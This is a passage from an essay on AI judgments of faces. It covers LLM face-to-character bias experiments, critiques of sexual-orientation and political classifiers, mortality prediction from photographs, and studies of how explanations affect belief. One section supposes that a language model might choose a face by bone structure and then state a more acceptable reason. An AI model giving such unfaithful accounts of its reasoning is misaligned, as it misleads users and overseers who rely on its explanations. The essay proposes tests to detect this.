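General-purpose language models can now judge a face on request, without the user supplying a training set of faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested four of these models in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. They showed a model two faces and asked it to choose, for example, the more competent person.

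Most of the faces were computer-generated. Earlier researchers had collected people's ratings of many faces, worked out which shapes and textures went with looking competent or trustworthy, and altered faces accordingly. The two faces in a pair were two, four or six standard deviations apart on the relevant scale. The computer-generated faces don't belong to real people, so no answer about them can be correct. A model without the bias would refuse or choose each face about equally often.

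GPT-4o chose the face that people tend to rate higher in 88% of trials on competence and 73% on trustworthiness. Lehr and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of the expected choice with the even odds of chance. The ratio was 7.2 for competence, which they call a large effect because it is above 4, and 2.7 for trustworthiness. The choices also depended on how different the faces were. On trustworthiness, the model made the expected choice in 97% of trials when the faces differed most and in 53%, no better than chance, when they differed least.

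The questions then became more serious. Asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time (odds ratio 2.2). Lehr and colleagues had dropped questions that the model refused to answer, so this figure doesn't show how often it would refuse such requests in general. They also asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The three newer models answered the competence and hiring questions as well:

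| Model | Chose the expected face as more competent (odds ratio) | Chose it for a job or investment (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% (7.2) | 75% (3.0) |
| GPT-5 | 94% (16.6) | 97% (32.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% (22.1) | 87% (6.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% (8.1) | 89% (8.4) |

On the job and investment questions, all three newer models, which reason step by step before answering, were more biased than GPT-4o. The comparison with people is less certain. Lehr and colleagues estimated that people would make the expected competence choice about 63% of the time, but they based this on earlier ratings of faces on a scale, not on choices between pairs.

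The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The models had to pick one of two faces with no other information, under instructions to rely on instinct if unsure, whereas an employer would normally supply a résumé. Still, those instructions would not have made a model pick the same kind of face 97% of the time if it had no tendency to link faces with character.

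### Whether the written reason is the real one

Lehr and colleagues analyzed which face each model picked, not the reasons it might give. But a user can easily ask for a reason, and a language model will usually produce a fluent one. Like a heat map, that reason is faithful only if it reflects what led to the choice.

A written reason may not show how a system reached its decision, and some explanation systems don't try to show this. Escalante and colleagues describe one that predicts a label for a picture and writes a text about why the label suits it, much as captioning software does. Such a text could describe the picture accurately but misstate how the classifier chose the label. Language models may also have learned to avoid certain statements without losing the associations behind them. Lewis (2025), in *Mixed Impressions*, reprints an abstract by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, who found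 that language models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have implicit biases. A model like that might well choose a face for its shape and then give a more acceptable reason, such as a calm or professional manner.

Banaji takes a similar view in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*. She compares the models to people, who have thoughts they can't easily report beneath a more presentable layer. If we can see only that layer, she says, "we won't know the machine's true thoughts". This is her interpretation, and the phrase "true thoughts" may credit the models with too much. Either way, a model's explanation of its choice is more output from the same model, and it needs checking like any other explanation.

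Researchers could use the artificial faces for such a check. Suppose a model picks one of two faces as more competent and writes that the person has a "confident expression". Researchers could show it a pair with identical expressions and different bone structure, then a pair with different expressions and identical bone structure. If its choices depended on bone structure and not on expression, the stated reason would be wrong. They could also swap the order of the faces, since a model that simply favored the first picture would still give a reason based on the face.

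If the reason passed and the model really had chosen the face for its confident expression, a recruiter would know which cue the model used but would still need evidence that people who look confident in photographs are better at the job.

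## From a predictive feature to a causal story: sexual orientation, politics and personality

People who learn which feature a classifier relies on usually want to know why it is predictive. If researchers can name a cause, a pattern in photographs becomes a claim about human nature, and the classifier gains credibility that accuracy alone can't give it. Sexual orientation is the example with the most evidence on both sides. The accuracy of the classifiers has held up fairly well, but the proposed cause has not.

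### The dating-site study

In 2018 Wang and Kosinski of Stanford University published a paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* on software that outperformed people at judging sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They had collected 35,326 photographs of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women from public profiles on a US dating website. Half of the people were gay, half were straight, and all were white.

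The labels came from the users themselves, which makes them much better than the labels in the criminality studies. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang point out that people looking for a partner have little incentive to lie about whom they want to meet. The sample still excludes bisexual people and anyone who keeps their orientation private. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object to sorting people into only two categories, and suggest that such a classifier should report a third when it is unsure.

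Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing network that engineers had trained to recognize celebrities across different photographs. It turns a face into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers then fitted a logistic regression to find which combinations of these numbers went with each label. They chose VGG-Face because a network that can recognize the same person on different days ought to rely on fixed features, such as the shape of the nose, and disregard passing ones, such as a smile.

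The classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges shown the same kind of pictures scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

Averaging five photographs cancels out accidents, such as bad light in one of them, but not habits. A man who wears glasses in one profile picture probably wears them in the other four. So the improvement is to be expected whether the classifier relies on anatomy or style. The 91% figure is also an AUC, not the share of men flagged as gay who are gay. Kosinski and Wang calculated that if the classifier ranked 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 53 of the top 100 would be straight.

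Wang and Kosinski concluded from the comparison with human judges that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) accepts the accuracy figures but disputes this conclusion. The software was trained on thousands of labeled faces, while the human judges had no training. People are also bad at combining weak clues. Someone may notice a baseball cap, a clean-shaven chin and a pair of glasses without knowing how much each changes the odds. For the same reason, a trained program would beat untrained people at blackjack without seeing any cards they couldn't.

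### From heat maps to hormones

To find out which regions mattered, Wang and Kosinski covered small parts of each picture and recorded how much the score changed. Their heat maps are red over the face and blue over the background. The informative areas included the nose, eyes, eyebrows, cheeks, hairline and chin for men, and the nose, corners of the mouth, hair and neckline for women.

They also trained a classifier on only the positions of facial landmarks, such as points along the jaw. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. This is their best evidence for an anatomical explanation, since few people can change the shape of their jaw.

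Finally, they blended faces into composites, much as Galton had. The composite gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the composite straight man. The composite lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the composite straight woman. She also had less eye make-up, darker hair, a higher neckline and less of a smile. Baseball caps left a shadow on the foreheads of the composite straight man and the composite lesbian.

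Calling Bullshit notes that these composites used only the 100 faces that the classifier rated most and least likely to be gay, so they exaggerate whatever differences exist in the whole sample. As a control, it proposes dividing the photographs into two random pools, training the classifier to tell the pools apart, and blending its most confident cases into composites. If those composites also looked different from each other, the differences between the original composites would mean much less.

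Wang and Kosinski connected the composites to the prenatal hormone theory, which concerns androgens, the hormones that drive male development. According to the theory, male fetuses that get too little androgen and female fetuses that get too much tend to grow up attracted to their own sex. Androgens also help to make men's and women's faces different, so by this theory gay men should have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones.

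The paper's abstract described the "gender-atypical facial morphology" of gay men and women as "consistent with the prenatal hormone theory". An earlier draft claimed that the results "provide strong support" for the theory, according to The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*. In the later *Author Note*, however, Kosinski and Wang write, "This study is not about sexual orientation or its origins". They add that they did not design the study to explore the theory, and that agreement with a theory does not prove it.

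They still hold to the theory, though. In the same document, they answer the charge that the classifier must be picking up something unrelated to the face by citing the heat maps, which they say clearly show it focusing on the face, and then, "perhaps most importantly", the match with the hormone theory. They are now defending the classifier with a theory that the paper had used the classifier's findings to support.

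Two claims can support each other if each has its own evidence and no rival account predicts the same match. The heat maps don't provide that evidence, because Kosinski and Wang removed the background before training, which left little to highlight except faces. As they state it, prenatal hormone theory predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as gender-atypical bones, so it could explain either the shape of a lesbian's jaw or her baseball cap. Lombroso's theory of crime became similarly flexible when he added epilepsy to atavism as an explanation.

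Calling Bullshit makes a related complaint, that the study put the theory at little risk. Had the faces shown no difference, the theory's supporters could have blamed the photographs or decided that the hormones affect behavior and not bone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of getting such composites is 90% if the hormone theory is true and 80% if it is false, because grooming and camera habits would produce them anyway. Seeing the composites should then raise a person's confidence in the theory only slightly, from 20% to 22%, for example.

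None of this refutes the hormone theory, which has its own literature and critics. Calling Bullshit lists other possible causes of a real difference in face shape, including shared genes, diet and exercise, and different treatment by other people. Researchers can't tell from dating-site photographs which of these explanations is correct.

### Eyeshadow, glasses and the height of the camera

The best-developed rival explanation comes from *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on machine learning at Google. The three asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their looks and habits, and also asked about their gender and sexual orientation.

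The answers matched most of what the composites show. Lesbians wore much less eyeshadow than straight women. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often and were more likely to like how they looked in them. Straight men were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 they were 75% more likely.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men's fainter beards might reflect low exposure to androgens before birth. But in the survey, men in their forties who were attracted to men had just as much facial hair as other men. A difference that disappears at 40 is unlikely to come from prenatal hormones and could easily come from fashion. Wang and Kosinski also connected the darker skin of the straight male composite with testosterone, but straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, so sun exposure could also explain it.

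Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then built deliberately crude classifiers from the survey. One compares a lesbian with a straight woman, guesses that whoever wears eyeshadow is straight, and flips a coin if both or neither do. It is right 63% of the time. If p is the share of straight women who wear eyeshadow and q is the share of lesbians who do, the expected accuracy is

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

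so 63% corresponds to a gap of 26 percentage points between the two groups. Six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raise the accuracy to 70%. The neural network had scored 71% for women from one photograph.

By contrast, nobody chooses their height. In the survey, 10% of lesbians and 5% of straight women were taller than five feet nine. That difference may well have a biological cause. But guessing that the taller of two women is the lesbian is right only 51% of the time, since most lesbians are not unusually tall. A correlation can therefore have a biological cause and still reveal almost nobody's orientation.

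Eyeshadow can't change the outline of a jaw, so the landmark results need another explanation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose camera angle. A photograph from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, and one from above does the reverse. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women hold it high, while gay people of both sexes hold it level, the composites would show the differences that Wang and Kosinski found. The composites' nostrils are consistent with this account, since they are more prominent in the straight man than in the gay man, and more prominent in the lesbian than in the straight woman.

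VGG-Face's output was supposed to be unaffected by pose and expression, but it evidently contains plenty of information about both. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, found that a classifier trained on that output could tell happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time and could pick out every face turned to the right in a set of 576 pictures.

These results show that presentation is enough to produce accuracy like Wang and Kosinski's for women, but not that the classifier relied on presentation. The survey respondents were not the people in the photographs, the survey has no comparable result for men, and the essay's camera angles are inferred from composites rather than measured.

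### What the replication showed

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested some of this on new data. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) used 20,910 photographs of people from many countries, again from dating sites. Leuner rebuilt the network classifier and the landmark classifier, and added one that used only a version of each photograph blurred into a five-by-five grid of colored squares. The table gives the AUC from a single photograph.

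| Classifier | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski's network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner's network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner's landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner's 25 colored squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Much of Leuner's study supports Wang and Kosinski. Using different photographs, he also predicted the sexual orientation label well above chance, and did better than Wang and Kosinski's human judges had. When he balanced his sample so that half the men in each group had facial hair, the AUC for men was 0.67, almost unchanged. Balancing for glasses gave the same figure. So neither facial hair nor glasses alone can explain the predictions, at least for men. He could not run the glasses test on women, because too few straight women wore them, and he did not test make-up.

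Leuner also tested his three classifiers on three pairs of portraits from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who had photographed themselves in stereotypically straight and stereotypically gay styles. Each classifier gave the same answer for both portraits of each person. Leuner calculated that this had a 1 in 512 chance of happening if each answer were an independent coin toss. But two pictures of one person share a face, a skin tone and, as he acknowledges, similar lighting and clothes, so almost any classifier would probably give matching answers. Six photographs are also too few to show that styling makes no difference.

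The camera-angle hypothesis did worse than its authors might have hoped. Leuner found only weak correlations between orientation and the angle of the head, the largest being 0.16 for how far men tilted their heads to one side. However, he had already thrown out pictures that the software measured as pitched more than ten degrees, which removed the clearest cases of a high or low camera. A weak correlation also matters more when the classifier is weak. If tilt follows a bell curve in both groups, a correlation of 0.16 would by itself give an AUC of about 0.59, compared with 0.68 for the whole network. (A sideways tilt doesn't change the distances between landmarks, so it can't explain that classifier.)

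The blurred pictures are harder to explain by anatomy. Twenty-five colored squares show no jaw or nose, yet they predicted orientation as well as the landmarks did. Leuner suggests that brightness, make-up, studio lighting or image processing might be responsible. Processing is a particular concern because, as he points out, different sites may compress images differently. All his straight users came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the photographs he downloaded of gay men and women came from two sites that cater only to them. This is a milder version of the flaw in Wu and Zhang's study, and we can't tell from his replication how much of the accuracy comes from differences between the people rather than between the sites' images.

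The anatomical details did not replicate either. Wang and Kosinski based their case for hormones on the outline of the face, which in their study was at least as informative as any other part. In Leuner's study, the outline was among the least informative parts, and the eyes were the most informative. If prenatal hormones shaped the jaw strongly enough to drive such a classifier, one would expect the jaw to matter in both samples. But the samples differed in age, ethnicity and country, and Leuner's included some transgender women, so the disagreement isn't decisive.

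Leuner leaves open how much the prediction depends on the shape of the face and how much on grooming and lifestyle. Kosinski and Wang count his thesis as a successful replication, and it does replicate the prediction. They are also right that the threat to privacy doesn't depend on the cause, because a government that persecutes gay people could use the software whether it detected the effects of hormones or of habits.

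### Sullivan's three equally opaque models

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the problem is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain. If so, a better look inside the network would not settle the matter.

She begins with a model whose every step anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbors were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but showing that they had divided an actual city took evidence about where people want to live and why they move, which researchers gathered years later. If institutional discrimination had caused all real segregation, this transparent model would have explained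 none of it.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicts 78 medical problems, among them schizophrenia. The last is Wang and Kosinski's. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The three networks are equally opaque. Their makers know how they trained them, but cannot follow in detail how they reach a particular output.
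2. They give us different amounts of understanding. The melanoma network gives the most and the orientation network the least.
3. So opacity cannot account for the difference.
4. What does differ is the evidence from outside each model that the things it tracks are connected with the phenomenon.
5. So knowing more about the inside of a model cannot replace that evidence.

The three models differ greatly in step 4. Doctors already decide which moles to biopsy mainly by how they look, and extensive research connects a mole's appearance with cancer, so the melanoma network works within an established science. Deep Patient is in between. It was oddly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than disease.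 Many of the features useful to the orientation network are grooming and photographic conventions, which have no connection with androgens, and she thinks the existing research largely counts against the proposed causes.

Step 3 has a small gap. If the three networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why we learn more from one than another, but it could still limit what we learn from all of them. Understanding how Deep Patient works internally might suggest a dozen hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have tested. The checkerboard fills the gap, though, because it shows that a fully transparent model can leave the causal question unanswered.

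Sullivan writes that saliency maps go a long way toward showing whether a model is suitable, since they can reveal a reliance on something irrelevant, such as snow in pictures of wolves. But explanations can undermine a causal story more easily than they can confirm it. If a perfect explanation showed that the orientation classifier relied entirely on eyeshadow, the hormone story would lose its evidence. If the classifier relied entirely on jaw width instead, researchers would still have to rule out camera effects, measure real jaws in three dimensions and compare them with actual hormone exposure.

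Link uncertainty is also a different problem from the one in the criminality studies, where the label was bad. "Gay" on a dating profile is a fairly good record of what the user meant by it. Even when a classifier has a sound label, high accuracy and a faithful explanation, its makers may not know why it works.

### Predicting death from a face

In the autumn of 2026, two journals published studies on predicting death from photographs of patients. They are a good test of Sullivan's argument because the label, death, is almost beyond dispute.

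One model comes from the Mass General Brigham hospital group. *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* describes the model's training on more than 40 million images of faces and then on 34,389 photographs of cancer patients. In the first stage, the software hid about three quarters of each picture and learned to fill in the missing part. In the second, it learned to give higher scores to patients who had died sooner.

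*The Lancet Digital Health* published the results on 20 October. *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that the researchers tested the model on 3,820 cancer patients it had not seen. It rated 122 of them as very high risk, and 64 of those (52%) died within 90 days. Of the 975 it rated safest, 20 died (2%). The quarter of patients with the highest scores died at 3.23 times the rate of the quarter with the lowest, after adjustment for age, sex, type of cancer, treatment and other factors. The researchers found the same pattern among 4,892 patients at a Dutch clinic.

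The other study, published in *Nature Communications* on 19 November, used photographs of 27,660 Danish emergency patients. *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死*, a commentary on both papers by the blogger 老孙去也 (2026), gives the model's AUC as 0.80 for death within three days and 0.77 for death within thirty. The model also identified high-risk patients among those whom the usual early-warning score had rated as fairly safe. But an earlier version of the paper indicates that some photographs may have been taken as late as 30 days after admission, and a nurse deciding whom to treat first would not have had those.

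The cancer researchers also made heat maps, in which the survival model relied most on the area beneath the eyes and around the bridge of the nose. A related model that estimates age relied more on the forehead, the temples and the folds beside the mouth. The researchers suggest that the survival model may be responding to the "Hippocratic face", the sunken eyes, hollow temples and sharpened nose that doctors have recognized since antiquity in people near death.

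This reasoning closely resembles Wang and Kosinski's. Both combine a map that marks part of the face with a theory of why that part should matter. The medical version is more believable, though the map adds little to its credibility. Doctors have seen wasting in dying patients for more than two thousand years, and we know how illness changes the face, since the body loses fat and muscle. The model also tracks a changing condition of the body rather than a fixed character.

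The researchers have not shown which bodily changes the model detects. Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, said that the statistical connection is real but that predicting an outcome doesn't mean understanding its cause. He also noted that a smile or a change of light can shift the age model's estimate by about two years, though this may not apply to the survival scores. Most of the American patients were white, so the results may not carry over to everyone.

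Researchers could narrow the gap by measuring fat loss around the eyes directly and checking whether the score varies with it. Photographing the same patients repeatedly would also help, since a person's bone structure and choice of glasses mostly stay the same while their health declines. *Face age could predict cancer survival* reports on a study published in April 2026 that used repeated photographs to measure how fast patients' faces aged.

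Even a well-understood score might not improve anyone's care. A doctor who sees an emaciated patient already knows that the outlook is poor. The best evidence that software can improve doctors' predictions comes from an earlier model, Harvard AIM's *FaceAge*. Its developers trained it on 58,851 people they presumed healthy. When doctors and researchers judged which of 100 patients in palliative care would live another six months, the model's estimates raised their AUC from 0.74 to 0.80. Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when doctors act on such scores. A high risk of death also doesn't prove that treatment would fail.

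### Politics from a plain photograph

Kosinski's later paper, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), gives better evidence for a signal in the face than the orientation study does. He analyzed pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given one liberal and one conservative, the software correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. When the two faces matched in age, sex and ethnicity, the software was still 69% accurate.

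Users had posted these pictures of themselves, so every objection about grooming and camera angle applies. In 2024, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang addressed most of those objections by taking the photographs themselves. Their 591 participants wore black T-shirts, pulled back their hair, removed jewelry and make-up, and looked at the camera with a neutral expression. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated at 0.22 with the participants' scores on a political questionnaire.

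That is a careful design, and critics who say that faces carry no information about politics have to address it. But the correlation is small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in political views. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the software would put two random participants in the right order about 57% of the time. On ordinary pictures of 3,401 politicians, the same model had a correlation of about 0.13, which by the same calculation means ordering roughly 54% of pairs correctly.

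Human raters reached 0.21 on the same standardized photographs, almost matching the software. Machines had done much better than people on self-posted pictures. Much of that advantage may have come from styling and photographic habits, which the laboratory had removed. But 591 faces may also be too few to train a good classifier, so the result only hints at this explanation.

The researchers found that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, which would be easy to explain with another hormone theory. In their reply about sexual orientation, Kosinski and Wang list three ways a face and a trait could become connected. Character could change the face, as when outgoing girls grow into more attractive women. The face could change character, because good-looking people get friendlier treatment and become more outgoing. Or something else, such as genes, hormones or upbringing, could affect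 both. The link between conservatism and a larger lower face could have arisen in any of these ways, and it could also reflect body weight or how people hold a neutral expression. The 2024 study measured the correlation but was not designed to distinguish between these causes. The researchers present it mainly as a warning about privacy, which doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

### Personality scores and pay

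*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), by Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue, applies the idea to the job market. The four economists used face-reading software on the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates to score each person on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted the rank of a graduate's business school, as well as their pay, seniority and job changes.

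The software came from a 2020 study by Alexander Kachur and colleagues, who trained it on selfies from about 12,000 volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Questionnaire answers are a better label than strangers' impressions, which ChaLearn's contest had used. On new faces, the software's scores had an average correlation of about 0.24 with the questionnaire results, which means it ranked two people correctly on a trait 58% of the time. The correlation was highest for conscientiousness, at about 0.36.

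So the photo scores share about 6% of their variation with the questionnaire, and it is unclear which part of them predicts pay. Suppose the questionnaire's measure of conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.15 with pay (an invented figure). If the photo score predicted pay only because it reflects conscientiousness, its correlation with pay should be about 0.36 × 0.15, or 0.05. A much higher figure would mean that the score also reflected something else in the photograph, such as attractiveness, an expensive portrait or the confidence of someone who already has a good job. Statistical significance wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because with 96,000 people even a correlation of 0.01 is significant.

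Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes, hormones and other people's reactions could connect faces with personality. Other people's reactions could also connect faces with pay directly. If recruiters prefer people who look conscientious, a score for looking conscientious will predict salaries even if it doesn't measure conscientiousness. The economists propose the scores as a research tool and discuss their use in hiring, but warn that such screening raises concerns about statistical discrimination and personal autonomy. An employer who adopted the scores would make them predict pay better, because people with the favored faces would get more of the good jobs.

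## What experiments show about explanations and belief

Heat maps, named concepts and causal stories lend a face classifier credibility only if people believe them, and "belief" can mean at least three things. A recruiter using the invented dishonesty classifier might see a red patch over an applicant's mouth. She may become surer that this applicant is dishonest, which is belief in one prediction. She may start relying on the classifier for other applicants, which is trust in a system. Or she may conclude that software can read honesty from faces, which is belief that the task has a scientific basis.

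A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. If the map highlighted the applicant's collar, the recruiter might reject the score and stop trusting the product, but still think that a better product could read character from faces. This third belief matters most for legitimation, because people can keep it after any particular classifier fails. Experiments on AI explanations have mostly measured the first two.

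### Irrelevant neuroscience and pictures of brains

Psychologists have come closer to measuring the third belief, using brain science instead of faces. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, including the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only restated that people misjudge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't help explain it.

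Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students found bad explanations more satisfying when the explanations mentioned the brain. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the added neuroscience. These ratings measure satisfaction with an explanation, and someone could find an explanation satisfying but still doubt the research behind it.

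Väth and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 430 people, who rated explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. For years the team had also run a simpler version in lectures, using only the example about knowing facts. Among 887 students, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the bad explanation's rating. So the effect depends a good deal on the readers and the text. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect on laypeople.

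*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested whether people prefer explanations containing neuroscience simply because those explanations are longer. The 322 participants did rate longer explanations higher, but including neuroscience raised ratings separately from length.

Research on pictures has produced less consistent results. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students short articles about fictitious brain studies with obvious errors in their reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves math skills because both activities activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the scientific reasoning about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture. In a second experiment, 128 students preferred articles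 with a brain image to articles with a colored activation map that looked less like a brain. That difference was smaller and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

The third experiment is the closest to face reading. McCabe and Castel gave 108 students a real BBC article titled "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" and asked whether they agreed that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector, which is a question about whether a task has a scientific basis. Students who saw a brain image agreed more, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. The image did not affect whether they thought the title summed up the results well.

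Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it, as they report in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. They ran the third experiment ten more times, with 1,971 people in all. When they combined their data with the original, the brain image added only 0.07 points, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.14. They also repeated Weisberg's experiment on written neuroscience five times and did reproduce that effect, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale.

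Heat maps are easy to compare with brain scans because both are colored pictures of part of a person and both make an abstract claim look physical. But the 2007 brain-scan result is weak evidence that heat maps persuade people, since the effect nearly vanished in larger samples.

Michael and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference between words and pictures, with opposite implications for face reading. The first is that the article already contained neuroscience language, so the picture had little left to add. A paper on face reading also contains technical language, along with an accuracy figure. If this is right, phrases such as "tight lips" and written reasons probably persuade people more than heat maps do. The second is that a picture of frontal lobe activity means nothing to people who don't know where the frontal lobes are. But everybody can recognize a mouth, and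 most people have opinions about what a tight one means, so a heat map over a face might persuade people more than a brain scan does.

People's existing opinions affect how persuasive they find an explanation. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the outcome fitted their existing beliefs, and criticized the same study when it did not. A heat map may likewise be most persuasive to people who already think that character shows in the face.

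### Slightly better decisions, without better judgement

In meta-analyses, AI explanations have small effects on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments on explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Compared with no help, AI advice with an explanation improved people's accuracy by about half a standard deviation, but most of this gain came from the advice. In studies that compared explained with unexplained advice, which had 7,706 participants, the explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

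Haag found a gain of 0.11 from explanations that show which parts of the input mattered, a category that includes heat maps. Explanations that gave similar examples or described what would change the output did no better, and the differences between types were not significant.

These figures measure how often people decide correctly, not any of the three beliefs. They are relevant to belief in single predictions, but a small gain in accuracy can hide a good deal of credulity. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept its answer whether it is right or wrong. People will then decide correctly in four more of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and incorrectly in one more of the 20 where it is wrong. Their accuracy rises by three percentage points, although they have become no better at telling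 good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of input. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance (following good advice and overruling bad advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they affected people's willingness to follow the AI about equally whether it was right or wrong. Participants overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

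The form of an explanation may affect credulity more than accuracy. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested professional tutors and online workers on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions from an AI led both groups to make mistakes, but highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect on how often they followed those suggestions. The tutors resisted wrong suggestions better than the online workers did when the suggestions came as a bare label or with highlighting, but not significantly better when they came with written reasoning alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which long written explanations caused overreliance because people believed plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. Highlighted words are the closest text equivalent of a heat map, so these results fit the brain experiments, in which words had more effect than pictures.

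### Trust in the system

The broadest evidence on the second kind of belief is *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies. The correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it was about 0.2, so the two shared about 4% of their variation. Atf and Lewis call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the usual standards. Most of the studies used questionnaires, and people may say they trust a system without acting on its advice.

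*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how people acted when they were given counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. People whose explanations gave a range of values relied on the AI more than people who got no explanation, but explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect. When the experiment hid key information about the cases, the difference between ranges and no explanation disappeared, and participants in every group, including those who got no explanation, followed the AI most of the time.

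This last result could apply to face reading. A recruiter looking at a photograph has no independent information about the applicant's honesty, which is like having the key information hidden. She might accept a score without an explanation because she has no other evidence. The classifier would then influence her more than it should, but the explanation would not be the cause.

Trust may also affect whether people look beyond an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims using an AI's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more tended to use the explanation more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations don't show whether trust made people skip the evidence or whether people who skipped it had less reason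 to lose trust. But skipping the evidence would be risky with a face classifier, because the evidence that matters, the source of the photographs and labels, isn't in the explanation.

### Empty reasons, beer reviews and birds

Some older experiments, much better known than these, don't clearly show that explanations create false trust, though people often cite them as proof.

The idea for the experiment on empty explanations came from a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who asked people at a library's copying machine to let someone go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. When the reason was only "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

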